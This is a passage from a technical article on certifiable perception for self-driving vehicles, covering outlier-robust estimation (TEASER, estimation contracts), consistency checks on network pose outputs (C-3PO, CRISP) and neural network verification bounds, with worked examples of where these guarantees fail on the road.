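where yᵢ is a measurement, fᵢ(x) is the value it would have at x without noise, and c is the largest error that the engineer expects from a good measurement. Any measurement with a larger error adds c², however wrong it is, so it no longer pulls on the estimate. A related method, maximum consensus, looks for the x that agrees with the most measurements to within c.

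The ceiling makes the problem much harder to solve. An equivalent form gives each measurement a switch ωᵢ, which is 1 to accept it and 0 to reject it, and adds ωᵢ‖yᵢ − fᵢ(x)‖² + (1 − ωᵢ)c² to the objective. Once the switches are fixed, only a least-squares problem remains, but 100 measurements allow about 10³⁰ settings. *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception* (Carlone, 2022) cites proofs that both truncated least squares and maximum consensus are inapproximable in the worst case. Under standard complexity-theoretic assumptions, this means that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a nearly optimal answer for every input.

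This is why certifiable algorithms may declare failure. The hardness result concerns problems with many unknowns, but truncated least squares with a single unknown is easy to solve exactly, and TEASER uses this.

### How TEASER splits the problem

TEASER aligns two clouds of 3D points. For a correct match between points aᵢ and bᵢ, it assumes that bᵢ = sRaᵢ + t plus noise of at most β, where the scale s, the rotation R and the shift t are unknown. Subtracting one match from another cancels the shift, and taking lengths cancels the rotation, so the ratio ‖bⱼ − bᵢ‖/‖aⱼ − aᵢ‖ estimates s. If β is 5 cm, this ratio is within 0.1 of s when aᵢ and aⱼ are 1 m apart, and within 0.025 when they are 4 m apart.

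The algorithm then works in four steps:

1. It finds the scale by voting. Each ratio is compatible with an interval of scales, and the set of compatible ratios changes only where an interval begins or ends. With K ratios there are at most 2K − 1 different sets, so the program computes the best scale for each set and keeps the one with the lowest cost.
2. It draws a graph in which each match is a node and an edge joins two matches whose ratio agrees with that scale. Correct matches all agree with one another, so they form a clique, a group in which every pair is joined. TEASER keeps the largest clique and discards everything else.
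3. It estimates the rotation from the matches that remain, using truncated least squares.
4. It finds each of the three coordinates of the shift by the same voting method as the scale.

Finding the largest clique can take exponential time, but it is usually quick when most matches are wrong, because wrong matches have few edges. In a simulation with 1,000 matches, this step cut the share of wrong matches to below 10 percent.

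The rotation step needs a relaxation. TEASER writes the rotation as a quaternion q, a unit-length vector of four numbers, and gives each pairwise measurement its own copy, which equals q if the measurement is accepted and −q if it is rejected. These copies replace the switches and turn the problem into the quadratic form that Shor's relaxation requires. With 100 measurements the matrix has only 404 rows, but the redundant constraints that tighten the relaxation add about 30,000 equations. Solving the relaxation with Mosek took about 1,200 s.

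TEASER++ avoids that computation by finding the rotation with graduated non-convexity, a heuristic that starts from an easily minimised, smoothed cost and gradually reshapes it into the truncated one. The heuristic works well with fewer than 80 percent outliers, and the clique step usually leaves a much smaller share. TEASER++ then tries to certify the result.

The multipliers are again not unique, because of the redundant constraints. Douglas-Rachford splitting searches for a suitable H by projecting a matrix in turn onto the set of matrices that the equations allow and the set of positive semidefinite matrices. If the two sets intersect, the process converges to a matrix in both.

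Even an unfinished search gives a bound. If the smallest eigenvalue of H is −λ and there are K measurements, the minimum is at most λ(K + 1) below the candidate's cost, because the K + 1 quaternions all have length 1. TEASER++ reports this gap as a fraction of the cost, so its bound includes the error that a fixed tolerance would ignore. In simulations with 100 measurements, the certifier accepted every correct rotation and rejected every incorrect one. It took an average of 24 rounds of 50 ms each, or 1.2 s.

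### Results with 99 percent outliers and with learned features

The best-known result comes from a simulation with 1,000 matches and a known scale. TEASER and TEASER++ found the right alignment when 99 percent of the matches were outliers, leaving ten good ones. RANSAC, limited to 60 s or about a million samples, succeeded at 98 percent. The results differ because RANSAC needs three good matches in one sample. It needs about 0.6 million samples for a 99 percent chance of drawing them at 98 percent outliers, and 4.6 million at 99 percent. When the scale was unknown, both versions of TEASER failed at 90 percent outliers.

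The outliers in these simulations were random points inside a sphere, which seldom agree with one another, and real outliers can be worse. For the indoor 3DMatch scans, Yang and colleagues computed the descriptors with the neural network 3DSmoothNet. They counted an alignment as correct if its rotation was within 10° and its shift within 30 cm of the truth. RANSAC's success rate with 1,000 samples was up to 12 percent lower than that of TEASER++, and the certified TEASER++ results had a higher success rate than either. Estimation was fast, but certification took more than 200 s on average on a server, although most cases finished within 100 s.

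One of the symmetric scenes on which TEASER++ failed was a hotel shower. The correct alignment had only three good matches, but because the room was symmetric, 57 matches were consistent with an alignment that was wrong by 180°. The largest clique contained none of the three good matches, so TEASER++ discarded them before it estimated the rotation. Its certificate covers the choice of inliers and the rotation together, but only among the matches that survive this pruning.

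### More general relaxations and faster certifiers

TEASER's method depends on the geometry of 3D alignment. *One Ring to Rule Them All* extended certification to other problems in 2020, and in 2021 Yang and Carlone introduced a general way to build the relaxations and a solver for them. They showed that adding variables can turn problems with truncated least squares, maximum consensus and several other robust costs into polynomial optimization problems. Lasserre's hierarchy, a standard sequence of increasingly large relaxations, then applies to them.

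The relaxations are hard to solve because they are large. For a problem with 100 unknowns, the second relaxation in the hierarchy has a matrix with 5,151 rows, and the fourth has almost 4.6 million. Even with fewer than 20 measurements, the smallest usable relaxation could be too large for existing solvers. Yang and Carlone left out products of variables that their problems did not need, which made the relaxation about 100 times smaller. The smaller relaxation remained exact with up to 60 to 90 percent outliers, depending on the application. One of their six applications was estimating the pose and shape of vehicles in the ApolloScape driving dataset.

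Standard solvers could handle only about 30 measurements even with the smaller relaxation. The new solver, STRIDE, handled about 100 by combining steps on the relaxation with fast local searches on the original problem. It was up to 100 times faster than other solvers on medium-sized problems, but Yang and Carlone described it as "still being far from real-time".

These timings are several years old. CP-Cert, the 2026 certifier described above, took less than a second on average to produce each successful certificate on real camera data. However, it certifies a different objective function, and far fewer of the matches in that data were wrong, so its results do not show that certification is equally fast when 95 percent of the matches are wrong.

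### Ten measurements, six of them wrong

In the hotel shower, the wrong alignment fitted more of the data than the right one, so faster certification would not have helped. To see the problem in numbers, suppose a vehicle is waiting at a red light and estimates its own speed from ten points in the camera image. Four points lie on the road and buildings and give speeds of −0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1 m/s. The other six lie on an oncoming lorry passing at 5 m/s, so each gives a forward speed of 5 m/s for the vehicle. Let c be 1 m/s, so no measurement can add more than 1 to the cost.

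| Estimated speed | Cost of the four good measurements | Cost of the six outliers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0.02 | 6 | 6.02 |
| 5 m/s | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The voting method proves that 5 m/s is optimal. No speed is within 1 m/s of both groups, so every estimate rejects at least four measurements and has a cost of at least 4. The certified answer is wrong by 5 m/s. Reducing c to 0.5 would not help, because the cost would still be lower at 5 m/s (1) than at 0 m/s (1.52).

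Carlone gives the same kind of example, a large moving object in front of a robot's camera, and says that robots often encounter many outliers that agree with one another. When outliers are in the majority, any method that returns a single estimate, including truncated least squares and maximum consensus, can be arbitrarily wrong.

### An estimation contract in full

An estimation contract states when this cannot happen. Carlone's contract for truncated least squares covers measurements of the form yᵢ = Aᵢ′x° + εᵢ, where x° is the ground truth, Aᵢ is a known matrix and εᵢ is noise. Rotating a known point fits this form, because the result is linear in the entries of the rotation matrix. Let n be the number of measurements and d the smallest number that can determine x, which is three for a rotation or for aligning two scans of known scale. Let γ be the sum of the squared errors of the inliers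 at x°. The contract makes three assumptions:

- **Noise:** every inlier has an error of at most c at the ground truth.
- **Number:** there are at least (n + d)/2 + γ/c² inliers.
- **Geometry:** any d inliers are enough to determine a single answer.

The outliers can take any values, including ones chosen by an adversary. If x̂ is an optimal solution, then

‖x̂ − x°‖ ≤ 2c√k / σ

Here k can be any whole number from d up to the number of inliers minus the number of outliers minus γ/c². Each group of k accepted measurements gives a stacked matrix, and σ is the smallest singular value of any of these matrices. It is near zero if some change in x would barely affect the measurements in at least one such group.

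The proof starts from the cost at the ground truth, which is at most γ plus c² times the number of outliers. An optimal solution cannot have a higher cost, so it can reject at most γ/c² more measurements than there are outliers. Given the assumed number of inliers, it must therefore accept at least d true inliers.

On those shared measurements, both x̂ and x° have errors of at most c. The difference between their predictions for k such measurements therefore has length at most 2c√k, and dividing this bound by σ gives a bound on the difference between x̂ and x°.

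The waiting vehicle has four good measurements out of ten, so it fails the number assumption, which requires at least six. If the lorry covered only four of the points and the other six lay on the road and buildings, the contract would hold. Both k and σ would be 1, and the bound would be 2 m/s, although the actual error would be close to zero. Even this bound would be too loose for the emergency braking rule described earlier.

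The assumption about the inliers' geometry matters as much as their number. Carlone fits a plane to 15 points, of which nine are inliers and six are outliers on another plane. Nine inliers are just enough if there is no noise. But four of them lie on the line where the planes cross, so the wrong plane fits ten points while the correct one fits nine. Those four points violate the assumption because three points on one line do not determine a plane.

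### How tight the contracts are

Carlone tested the bound by estimating rotations from 50 simulated measurements with random outliers. The estimates were certified as optimal and off by less than 1°. But the bound for groups of five measurements was larger than the maximum possible distance between any two rotation matrices, so it gave no information. Larger groups should tighten the bound, but there are too many of them to check. A version based on the true inliers gave a better bound, but the true inliers are not known on a vehicle.

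Under TEASER's own contract, the error in the shift is at most (9 + 3√3)β, where β is the noise bound, provided that the rotation certificate is valid and certain other conditions hold. The indoor scans used a noise bound of 5 cm, which gives a maximum error of 71 cm, more than twice the 30 cm that Yang and colleagues allowed for a correct alignment. The contract also assumes that the true inliers belong to the largest consistent group, which was not the case in the hotel shower.

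These contracts apply only after a relaxation has produced a certified optimum. Carlone also derived contracts that hold whether or not the relaxation is tight. One requires, roughly, that any error in x show up in more than a few measurements. Real image data usually met this condition, but the smallest relaxation the theorem covers tolerates only about one outlier in 10,000 measurements. Larger relaxations raised the limit, but it stayed below 0.5 percent. Another contract allows more outliers in principle, but its condition on the inliers is stricter, and in the rotation problem it held only when there were almost no outliers.

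### What a vehicle can check while driving

A vehicle cannot confirm all of the assumptions, because several of them refer to the ground truth.

| Condition | What software can check while driving |
|---|---|
| The estimate is optimal | Everything, if it finds a certificate in time |
| There are enough true inliers | It can sometimes prove that there are not |
| True inliers have errors of at most c | Nothing directly, since the errors depend on the ground truth |
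| Inliers determine a single answer | The geometry of the accepted measurements only |

If the contract's assumptions hold, an optimal solution must accept at least (n + d)/2 measurements, so if it accepts fewer, an assumption has failed. Meeting this threshold doesn't prove that the assumptions hold. The waiting vehicle accepts six measurements out of ten, which is enough to meet the threshold, but all six are wrong.

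This check would also reject most of the cases for which TEASER is known. With 95 percent outliers, a correct solution accepts far less than half of the matches, so the contract cannot support it. Yang and colleagues offer a different guarantee for such cases. It requires that the good matches have no noise, that the outliers are random, and that the solution fits its accepted matches perfectly and has a valid rotation certificate. Three good matches that do not lie on a line are then enough to recover the exact alignment with probability 1. However, the vehicle would have to know that the outliers are random, and some are not, such as points on a passing lorry.

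Residuals (the differences between measurements and predictions) cannot establish the noise assumption either. Every accepted measurement has a residual below c by construction, and the six points on the lorry have residuals of zero. An engineer can set c from test data, but then the guarantee depends on the sensor behaving the same way on the road. Geometric checks are more useful, and they appear again in tests of network outputs against known shapes.

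When outliers may be in the majority, software can return a list of estimates instead of one. Carlone adapted one such method, list-decodable regression, with a contract guaranteeing that at least one estimate on the list is probably close to the truth. If 40 percent of the measurements are inliers, 25 estimates are enough to make the probability 99.6 percent, provided that the inliers meet the strict condition mentioned above and the software is given the share of inliers. For the waiting vehicle, the list should include both 0 and 5 m/s. The planner could then allow for both speeds, but the list does not identify the right one.

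### When the sensors leave a direction free

An answer can also be wrong when every measurement is correct. A vehicle that locates itself by its distance from vertical street lights can determine its position on the road, but not its height. Moving the estimate straight up changes none of the distances, so infinitely many poses fit the measurements equally well.

*Towards Certifiable State Estimation under Observability Degeneracy* (Song, 2026), an October preprint, examines certificates when the sensors do not determine the state. An interior-point solver then mixes the matrices of many optimal poses, and the usual way of extracting a pose from the mixture can give an invalid one. But the relaxation still has the same minimum as the original problem, provided that it would be tight if the sensors did determine the state. A local solver can therefore supply a valid pose, and the usual test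 of H can certify that no other pose has a lower objective value. CP-Cert's assumption of a unique optimum does not hold here.

Song's method, RASER, searches only in the directions that the measurements determine and leaves the others at their starting values. It then recovers the multipliers and tests H. Song tried it in one simulation, with parallel street lights and 35 percent outliers:

| Method | Rotation error | Horizontal error | Height error | Cost |
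|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary local solver | 16.18° | 0.87 m | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Local solver that ignores free directions | 23.85° | 1.11 m | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| General semidefinite solver | 0.000136° | 0.07 m | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| RASER | about 10⁻¹³ ° | about 10⁻¹⁴ m | 0.00 | 0.33 |

The last two rows have the same cost but different heights, as expected when the data contain no information about height. RASER's height error of zero must therefore come from its starting value. The tiny rotation error suggests that the good measurements had almost no noise, so we can't use the simulation to judge how accurate the method would be on a road. Song claims that recovering the multipliers takes less than a microsecond but gives no measured timings.

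The test also uses a tolerance that grows as the measurements determine the state less well. Song derives it so that rounding errors and an unfinished local search don't cause the test to reject an optimal pose. The tolerance reduces these false alarms, but it also weakens the proof, especially when the measurements determine the state poorly.

The eigenvalues of H provide another check. Song proves that H has at least two zero eigenvalues if the pose can move in some direction without changing any measurement. Every optimal solution satisfies Hx = 0, so if H is positive semidefinite and has only one zero eigenvalue, no other pose has the same cost. Software could count the eigenvalues close to zero and, if more than one is, report the height as unknown instead of passing a starting value to the planner. A uniqueness check would not help the waiting vehicle, because 5 m/s is the only speed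 with the lowest cost.

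## Checking a network's output against the sensor data and a known shape

The certificates described so far do not check the front end's output. If a network mistakes the back of a parked van for its front and places every keypoint accordingly, the keypoints still agree with one another. The back end then finds the pose that fits them, proves it optimal and returns a heading that is wrong by 180°. In *Certifiable Object Pose Estimation*, Talak, Peng and Carlone (2023) point out that a pipeline with a certified back end can still fail without notice if the feature detector is badly wrong. To catch such failures, they compare the final pose with the raw sensor data. This comparison works for any estimate, whether from a solver or straight from a network.

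### Two conditions that bound the error

The theory begins with a model of how sensor data arise. The unknown truth Z*, for example the surface of the van at its real position, produces the data X through a function φ, so X = φ(Z*). Other outputs might have produced the same data. Together with Z* they form the solution space

S(X) = {Z : φ(Z) = X}

An output Z is ζ-correct if d(Z, Z*) ≤ ζ, where d is the distance between two outputs. Since Z* is unknown, Talak and colleagues replace this test with two conditions that do not mention it:

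- Observable correctness: Z lies in S(X), so the output could have produced the data.
- Non-degeneracy: the diameter of S(X), meaning the largest distance between any two of its members, is below δ.

If both conditions hold and δ is at most ζ, the output is ζ-correct. Z* lies in S(X) because it produced X, and Z lies in S(X) by observable correctness. Any two members of S(X) are less than δ apart, so d(Z, Z*) < δ ≤ ζ.

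This proof doesn't depend on how the software found Z. The pose only has to agree with the data, even if it doesn't minimise an objective function. Talak and colleagues compare non-degeneracy to an estimation contract, since both exclude data that would allow very different answers.

For example, suppose a lorry 2.5 m wide stands ahead, and cars on both sides hide all but a strip of its back. If the strip is 2.2 m wide, the lorry's estimated position can vary sideways by only 0.3 m while its back still covers every measured point, so any estimate that fits the points is within 0.3 m of the true sideways position. If the strip is only 1.5 m wide, an estimate could fit every point perfectly and still put the lorry 1 m too far to one side.

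The exact solution space S(X) is often too hard to compute, so software uses a larger set S̄(X) that contains it. The checker remains sound, because Z* lies in S(X) and therefore in S̄(X). But the larger set makes non-degeneracy harder to satisfy, so the checker is less complete. If the software lets points lie up to 15 cm beyond either edge of the lorry, the range for the 2.2 m strip grows from 0.3 m to 0.6 m. A vehicle that needs 0.5 m accuracy must then reject an estimate that the exact set would have supported. A set that was too small would be worse, because it might leave out the truth.

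### C-3PO

Talak and colleagues built a pose estimator on this theory and called it C-3PO. It needs a CAD model of the object (a digital 3D drawing) and a cloud of measured points from the visible part of its surface. A neural network first marks the object's keypoints, including hidden ones. A corrector then adjusts the keypoints to minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − x̂ⱼ‖² + γ‖y − ŷ‖²

where xᵢ are the n measured points, y the corrected keypoints, x̂ⱼ and ŷ the points and keypoints of the CAD model at the resulting pose, and γ a weight. The first term, the half-Chamfer loss, averages the squared distance from each measured point to the nearest point of the model. It ignores distances in the other direction, because the far side of an object produces no measurements.

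Gradient descent may not find the best correction, but this does not affect soundness, because a bad fit should fail the check that follows. In a simulation with a chair, Talak and colleagues displaced about 80 percent of the keypoints at random. Without the corrector, no pose passed the check when the displacements were a fifth of the chair's diameter or more, whereas with it, more than 90 percent still passed when the displacements were close to half the diameter.

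Observable correctness requires every measured point to lie within a tolerance ε of the model. For non-degeneracy, C-3PO uses groups of keypoints that an engineer has chosen because seeing them determines the pose. In at least one group, every keypoint must have a measured point nearby. A mug, for example, needs measured points near its handle. For a box, enough corners must have measured points nearby to show that three sides are visible.

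An output that passes both checks is ζ-correct for any ζ greater than ε plus the largest possible noise, provided that the noise is bounded, the groups determine the pose, and the tolerances are small enough for the groups to work. With a tolerance of 10 cm and noise of up to 3 cm, the bound would be 13 cm, far tighter than the 1 m bound used in the braking example.

The bound limits the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point on one surface to the other, but it doesn't always limit the error in the heading. An ordinary van has a sloping bonnet, so if the front is visible, a reversed pose would leave measured points off the model. But a box trailer looks nearly the same from either end, so its estimated surface can be right to within a few centimetres while its estimated heading is wrong by 180°. The braking rule doesn't use the heading, but a module that predicts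 the trailer's path would.

The checks also supply training data. C-3PO's network is first trained on simulated clouds, then on unlabelled ones, using only the outputs that pass observable correctness. On rendered depth data of a car, the share of accurate poses rose from 0 percent before this self-training to 80 percent after it. However, self-training reduces the same misfit that the check measures, and it does not exclude degenerate views. The network can therefore learn to pass observable correctness with wrong poses, so the final guarantee depends heavily on non-degeneracy.

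### A perfect score on 16 caps

Talak and colleagues counted a pose as accurate if the average distance between the estimated and true surfaces was below 5 percent of the object's diameter, or below 2 cm for household objects from the YCB dataset. The two boxes in this table come from YCB, and the cap and mug from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models:

| Object | Accurate, all outputs | Pass observable correctness | Accurate among these | Pass both checks | Accurate among these |
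|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 78% | 100% | 78% | 32% | 100% |
| Mug | 68% | 82% | 83% | 22% | 100% |
| Cracker box | 68% | 98% | 69% | 42% | 100% |
| Pudding box | 50% | 46% | 26% | 8% | 100% |

Checking observable correctness alone rejected none of the inaccurate cap poses, because a cap whose visor is hidden fits the points in many orientations. For the pudding box, the accepted poses were accurate only about half as often as the full set, because a box with one visible face fits well in several wrong poses. Also requiring non-degeneracy removed every inaccurate output, but also most of the accurate ones.

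The perfect scores come from very few cases. Each ShapeNet object had 50 test clouds, so 16 cap poses and 11 mug poses passed both checks. The paper gives no count for the YCB objects, but their percentages are all consistent with 50 clouds each, which would mean 21 poses for the cracker box and four for the pudding box. Even if the true error rate for certified cap poses were 17 percent, 16 independent poses would all be right about one time in 20. The same is true for 11 mug poses at an error rate of 24 percent.

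Pooling the results gives a stronger test. For the ten objects the paper reports with a real non-degeneracy check, about 176 outputs passed both checks, and all were accurate. Even if these cases were independent and equally difficult, they could not rule out an error rate of 1.7 percent at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a vehicle that certifies ten frames a second would issue a wrong certificate every six seconds on average.

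The score is also an average distance, whereas the theorem limits the largest error. An average can hide a large error in a small part of an object, as Talak and colleagues note in explaining their choice of the Hausdorff distance. The theorem's limit is not always tight, however, and for the cap the tolerance alone was 10 percent of the diameter.

The result for the car is the most relevant to driving. After self-training, 80 percent of the estimated car poses were accurate, but only 6 percent passed the observable correctness check. The 100 percent accuracy reported for certified car poses is based on just three point clouds. At that pass rate, a vehicle would have no certified pose for the car ahead in 94 percent of frames.

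### Which assumptions hold on a road

The theorem assumes that the object has exactly the shape of the CAD model. C-3PO can sometimes detect when it doesn't. Talak and colleagues trained it separately on a table, a chair, a bottle, a laptop and a skateboard, and each version rejected every point cloud from the other four objects. This doesn't show whether it can distinguish two hatchbacks, which differ much less than a table and a bottle. The check is also one-sided, so a model that is too large can pass. If the lidar sees only the flat back of a car 1.6 m wide, a model 1.8 m wide can cover all the points. The distance to the car would be right, but the gap beside it could seem up to 20 cm narrower than it is.

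The noise bound is harder to check. A single point beyond the tolerance makes C-3PO reject the pose, which errs on the side of safety. An error shared by all the points is more dangerous. If a faulty lidar adds half a metre to every range, all the points on the car ahead move back together, and the model fits them just as well at the wrong distance.

The groups of keypoints are not proven to work either. Talak and colleagues picked them by hand because they considered it hard to derive groups that provably meet their definition. They judged that any view of most objects would determine the pose, so they left the group empty for those objects, which means the non-degeneracy check always passes. They also set the tolerance by hand, and suggest choosing it by grid search or by checking whether the accepted models line up with the points. Labelled calibration data could tie such a threshold to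 a chosen error rate, as in conformal prediction, but that guarantee would be statistical. The proof is valid, but the experiments do not establish that its conditions held for the objects tested.

### When the outline is wrong

C-3PO also assumes that the object's points have already been separated from the rest of the scene. On a vehicle, another neural network would usually do this, so the gap between front end and back end also exists at that earlier stage. If the network's outline of the object includes part of the road, X will contain points that don't belong to the object.

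*A Correct-and-Certify Approach to Self-Supervise Object Pose Estimators via Ensemble Self-Training* (Shi, Talak and colleagues, 2023) allows for such errors. Its corrector uses truncated least squares to limit the influence of stray points on the pose. Its 3D check requires only 90 percent of the points to lie near the model, and its 2D check requires the model, projected into the image, to cover enough of the object's outline. Two networks, one using colour images and the other coloured point clouds, each train on the accepted poses from both. On household objects, 28 percent of the image network's poses and 67 percent of the point-cloud network's passed the checks. Together, the networks produced an acceptable pose for 70 percent of inputs.

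The paper states that these checks carry no formal guarantee. They do not test non-degeneracy, and the theory assumes a perfect outline. On T-LESS, a dataset of industrial parts with little texture, only 79 percent of accepted poses were accurate for one part and 85 percent for another. The rest were silent failures. The thresholds were also lenient. For ten of the 21 household objects, the drawn model had to cover only a little over 5 percent of the outline. The networks trained on the unlabelled test images, so the results do not show how well they would do on new images.

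On a road, ignoring a tenth of the points can mean missing a pedestrian. Suppose a pedestrian stands against a parked van and accounts for 8 percent of the points inside the van's outline. The van's pose can still pass the 3D check, and the software would discard the pedestrian's points as noise.

### Estimating the shape as well as the pose

A vehicle cannot carry an exact model of every object it meets, so *CRISP* (Shi, Talak and colleagues, 2024) estimates an object's shape as well as its pose. One network converts the image into a shape code, and a second turns the code into a function that gives the signed distance from any point to the object's surface. When the shape and pose are correct, this distance is close to zero for every measured point, so the consistency check requires it to be small for a chosen share of them. The corrector only blends shapes from the training set, because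 codes outside these blends produced implausible objects.

CRISP also checks whether the points determine the blend. It builds a matrix F whose entries are the signed distances from each measured point to each known shape. If F′F has an eigenvalue of zero, several blends can fit equally well. In one sequence of views of a mug, the smallest eigenvalue rose sharply when the handle appeared. This check assumes the estimated pose is correct, so it doesn't cover cases where an error in the shape compensates for an error in the pose.

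At first, with a network trained on rendered images, only 6.1 percent of outputs passed without a corrector, 10.7 percent with a fast corrector and 16.6 percent with a slow one. The fast corrector took 0.25 s on average, during which a vehicle at 20 m/s travels 5 m. The slow one took at least 3.8 s, during which the same vehicle travels at least 76 m. The experiments also used correct outlines and correct links between views of the same object.

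An unknown shape makes the solution space larger. A lorry 7 m long and one 16 m long can produce the same points when seen from directly behind. The Hausdorff distance between them is 9 m, so non-degeneracy fails for any useful δ. Yet the points determine the distance to the lorry's back, which the braking rule uses. A check designed for driving could measure d only on the surface nearest the vehicle, and would then reject far fewer usable estimates.

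Some later methods avoid estimating an arbitrary shape by handling only objects with few possible forms. *Test-Time Certifiable Self-Supervision to Bridge the Sim2Real Gap* (2024) covers satellites whose CAD model is available, seen by cameras that record changes in brightness. *Box Pose and Shape Estimation and Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Warehouse Automation* (2025) extends the approach to boxes and replaces the CAD model with SAM2, a general-purpose network for outlining objects.

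Debonnet, Higuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Part-wise Certified State Estimation of Articulated Objects from Passive Stereo*, certify hinged objects one part at a time. Their main example is a folding carton seen by two cameras. The software fits a hinged CAD model to corners that networks find in both images, then tests whether the fitted corners land within a few pixels of the detected ones. In the real test recordings, 29 readings of the carton's end panels were wrong by more than 10 mm. A certificate for the whole frame accepted 12 of these. The certificates for individual parts accepted none, but they kept only 16 of 90 readings. In simulation, the part certificates were less reliable, rejecting 72 to 100 percent of errors above 10 mm, depending on the object.

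Debonnet and colleagues say that their certificates guarantee consistency with the images and the model, "not correctness". An error common to both cameras can pass the check. Their software also keeps a hidden part at its last certified angle, so it misses any movement until the part is visible again. A vehicle using the same method would treat a parked car's door as still closed if the door opened out of view.

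### Pedestrians, lane markings and debris

The objects in these experiments are mostly household goods, furniture, boxes and satellites, so the results do not establish how far the method extends to other things on a road. A pedestrian bends at many joints and may wear a long coat or pull a suitcase. A model flexible enough to fit these variations will fit the same points in many ways, especially when a parked car hides the legs. Certifying parts separately might work for a visible torso, but Debonnet and colleagues' method depends on distinct corners, which a torso lacks, and its front and back are similar enough to leave the walking direction uncertain.

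Lane markings have known widths and dash lengths, and a map may contain their positions. Paint is too thin to show up as a shape in a point cloud, so the check would have to use brightness. A solid line looks the same all along its length, so it leaves the vehicle's position along the road undetermined, just as the street lights left its height undetermined. After roadworks, an old line and a new one can both match the template, and their geometry is not enough to determine which is valid.

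There is no shape model for unknown debris. If the network labels a fallen ladder as a motorcycle, the consistency check will probably reject the pose, which at least gives the vehicle a warning. If the network misses the ladder, there is no output to check. Software could address this by treating as obstacles all lidar points that match neither the road surface nor any certified object. But at C-3PO's pass rate for its car, those points would include nearly all the traffic, and the planner would have no certified class or heading for most of the vehicles around it.

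## Bounds computed from the network itself

The consistency checks described above apply to any estimate, because they do not depend on how the software produced it. Neural network verification instead uses the network's weights. Because these do not change after training, a program can calculate which outputs are possible for a whole set of inputs, including images that no camera has recorded. The results are proofs about the network's arithmetic, and they limit the error in a distance or a heading only if something links the set of inputs to the real scene.

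### From a set of inputs to a set of outputs

Most networks alternate weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function, usually ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose a small network has inputs a and b in [0, 1] and computes y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a). This is the absolute difference between the inputs, so y always lies in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic tracks only the lowest and highest value of each number. Both differences lie in [−1, 1], so it bounds each ReLU by [0, 1] and the sum by [0, 2]. This bound is sound but twice as wide as the true range, because interval arithmetic doesn't account for the fact that the two ReLUs cannot both be positive. In a deep network, this excess can grow from layer to layer.

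A linear relaxation keeps more of that information. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never below 0 and never above the line (z + 1)/2. The two upper lines are (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. When the program adds them, the inputs cancel and the sum is 1, which gives the correct range of [0, 1]. CROWN, a widely used verifier, bounds each ReLU this way, with one line above and one below. Interval arithmetic takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Linear bounds take more because the program must also keep a coefficient for every input.

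The lines are still loose in places. When x₁ equals x₂, the output is 0, but the lines allow values up to 1, and a later layer may amplify the difference. Branching removes this slack by treating x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ ≥ x₁ as separate cases. In each case, every ReLU is either zero or equal to its input, so no relaxation is needed.

The drawback is that the number of cases can double with every ReLU. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, verify steering networks for simulated cars, the smallest of which has 5,152 ReLUs. In the worst case, the number of cases for that network would have 1,551 digits. Splitting the input ranges instead takes little computation only when there are few inputs. Halving both ranges in the tiny network gives four squares, but halving the range of every colour value in an 84 × 28 image gives 2⁷⁰⁵⁶ boxes.

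### Exact verification and rounding errors

Exact verification means deciding whether any allowed input produces an output that breaks a stated limit. *Reluplex* (2017) proved that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm is fast on all of them. The problem is hard because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Similarly, 1 − a negates a. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 forces an input x between 0 and 1 to be exactly 0 or 1. Finding an input that breaks the limit can then require solving the puzzle.

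Some networks may be much easier to analyse than the worst case. The Reluplex algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear problems. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), it lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, corrects the inconsistencies as it runs, and often does not need to split a ReLU into two cases. It handled networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system that were ten times larger than those earlier methods could analyse. But those networks take only a few numbers about two aircraft as input, while a camera image contains thousands of numbers.

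A bound proved for real numbers can also fail on a computer, because the computer rounds them. For example, when x is between 0.6 and 1, the network ReLU((x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216) outputs x in exact arithmetic, so a verifier can prove that the output is at least 0.6. In single precision, the format that many networks use, the sum rounds to 16,777,216 and the output is 0.

Trained networks rarely contain such large numbers, so the usual error is tiny, but it matters when a bound only just meets its limit. A verifier can guard against this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. It also has to allow for the order in which the vehicle's processor adds numbers, because that order can change the rounding. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, so its results need the same care as the optimality certificates with tolerances described earlier.

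### Why a bound on pixels does not bound the distance

Verifiers usually start from one image and let each pixel vary a little, for example by two of its 256 brightness levels. If the car ahead is 21 m away and the network estimates 24 m, a verifier might prove that no such change moves the estimate by more than 0.2 m. The proof would be valid, but the car would still be 3 m closer than estimated. A network that output 24 m for every image would do even better on this test, with a proven change of zero.

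The set of images also poorly matches what cameras record on the road. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel, so a range of pixel values wide enough to cover it would give a useless bound. Ghalan and colleagues add that a range stretching from a daytime image to a night-time one also contains images that no camera could produce.

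To bound the error in an estimated distance, the verifier needs a description of the images each distance can produce. For a flat object of known size, this can be calculated from geometry. A sign 0.75 m wide that faces a camera with a focal length of 533 pixels appears 400/Z pixels wide at a distance of Z metres, or 20 pixels wide at 20 m. If the pixel grid leaves that width uncertain by one pixel either way, the sign must be between 19.0 m and 21.1 m away. At 40 m, the same uncertainty gives a range from 36.4 m to 44.4 m.

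This bound applies to the real error and needs no training data, but it assumes that the camera is calibrated, the sign has the expected size and its edges are visible. Official standards specify the shapes of signs and runway markings, but no comparable standard exists for pedestrians.

### Known signs and runway markings

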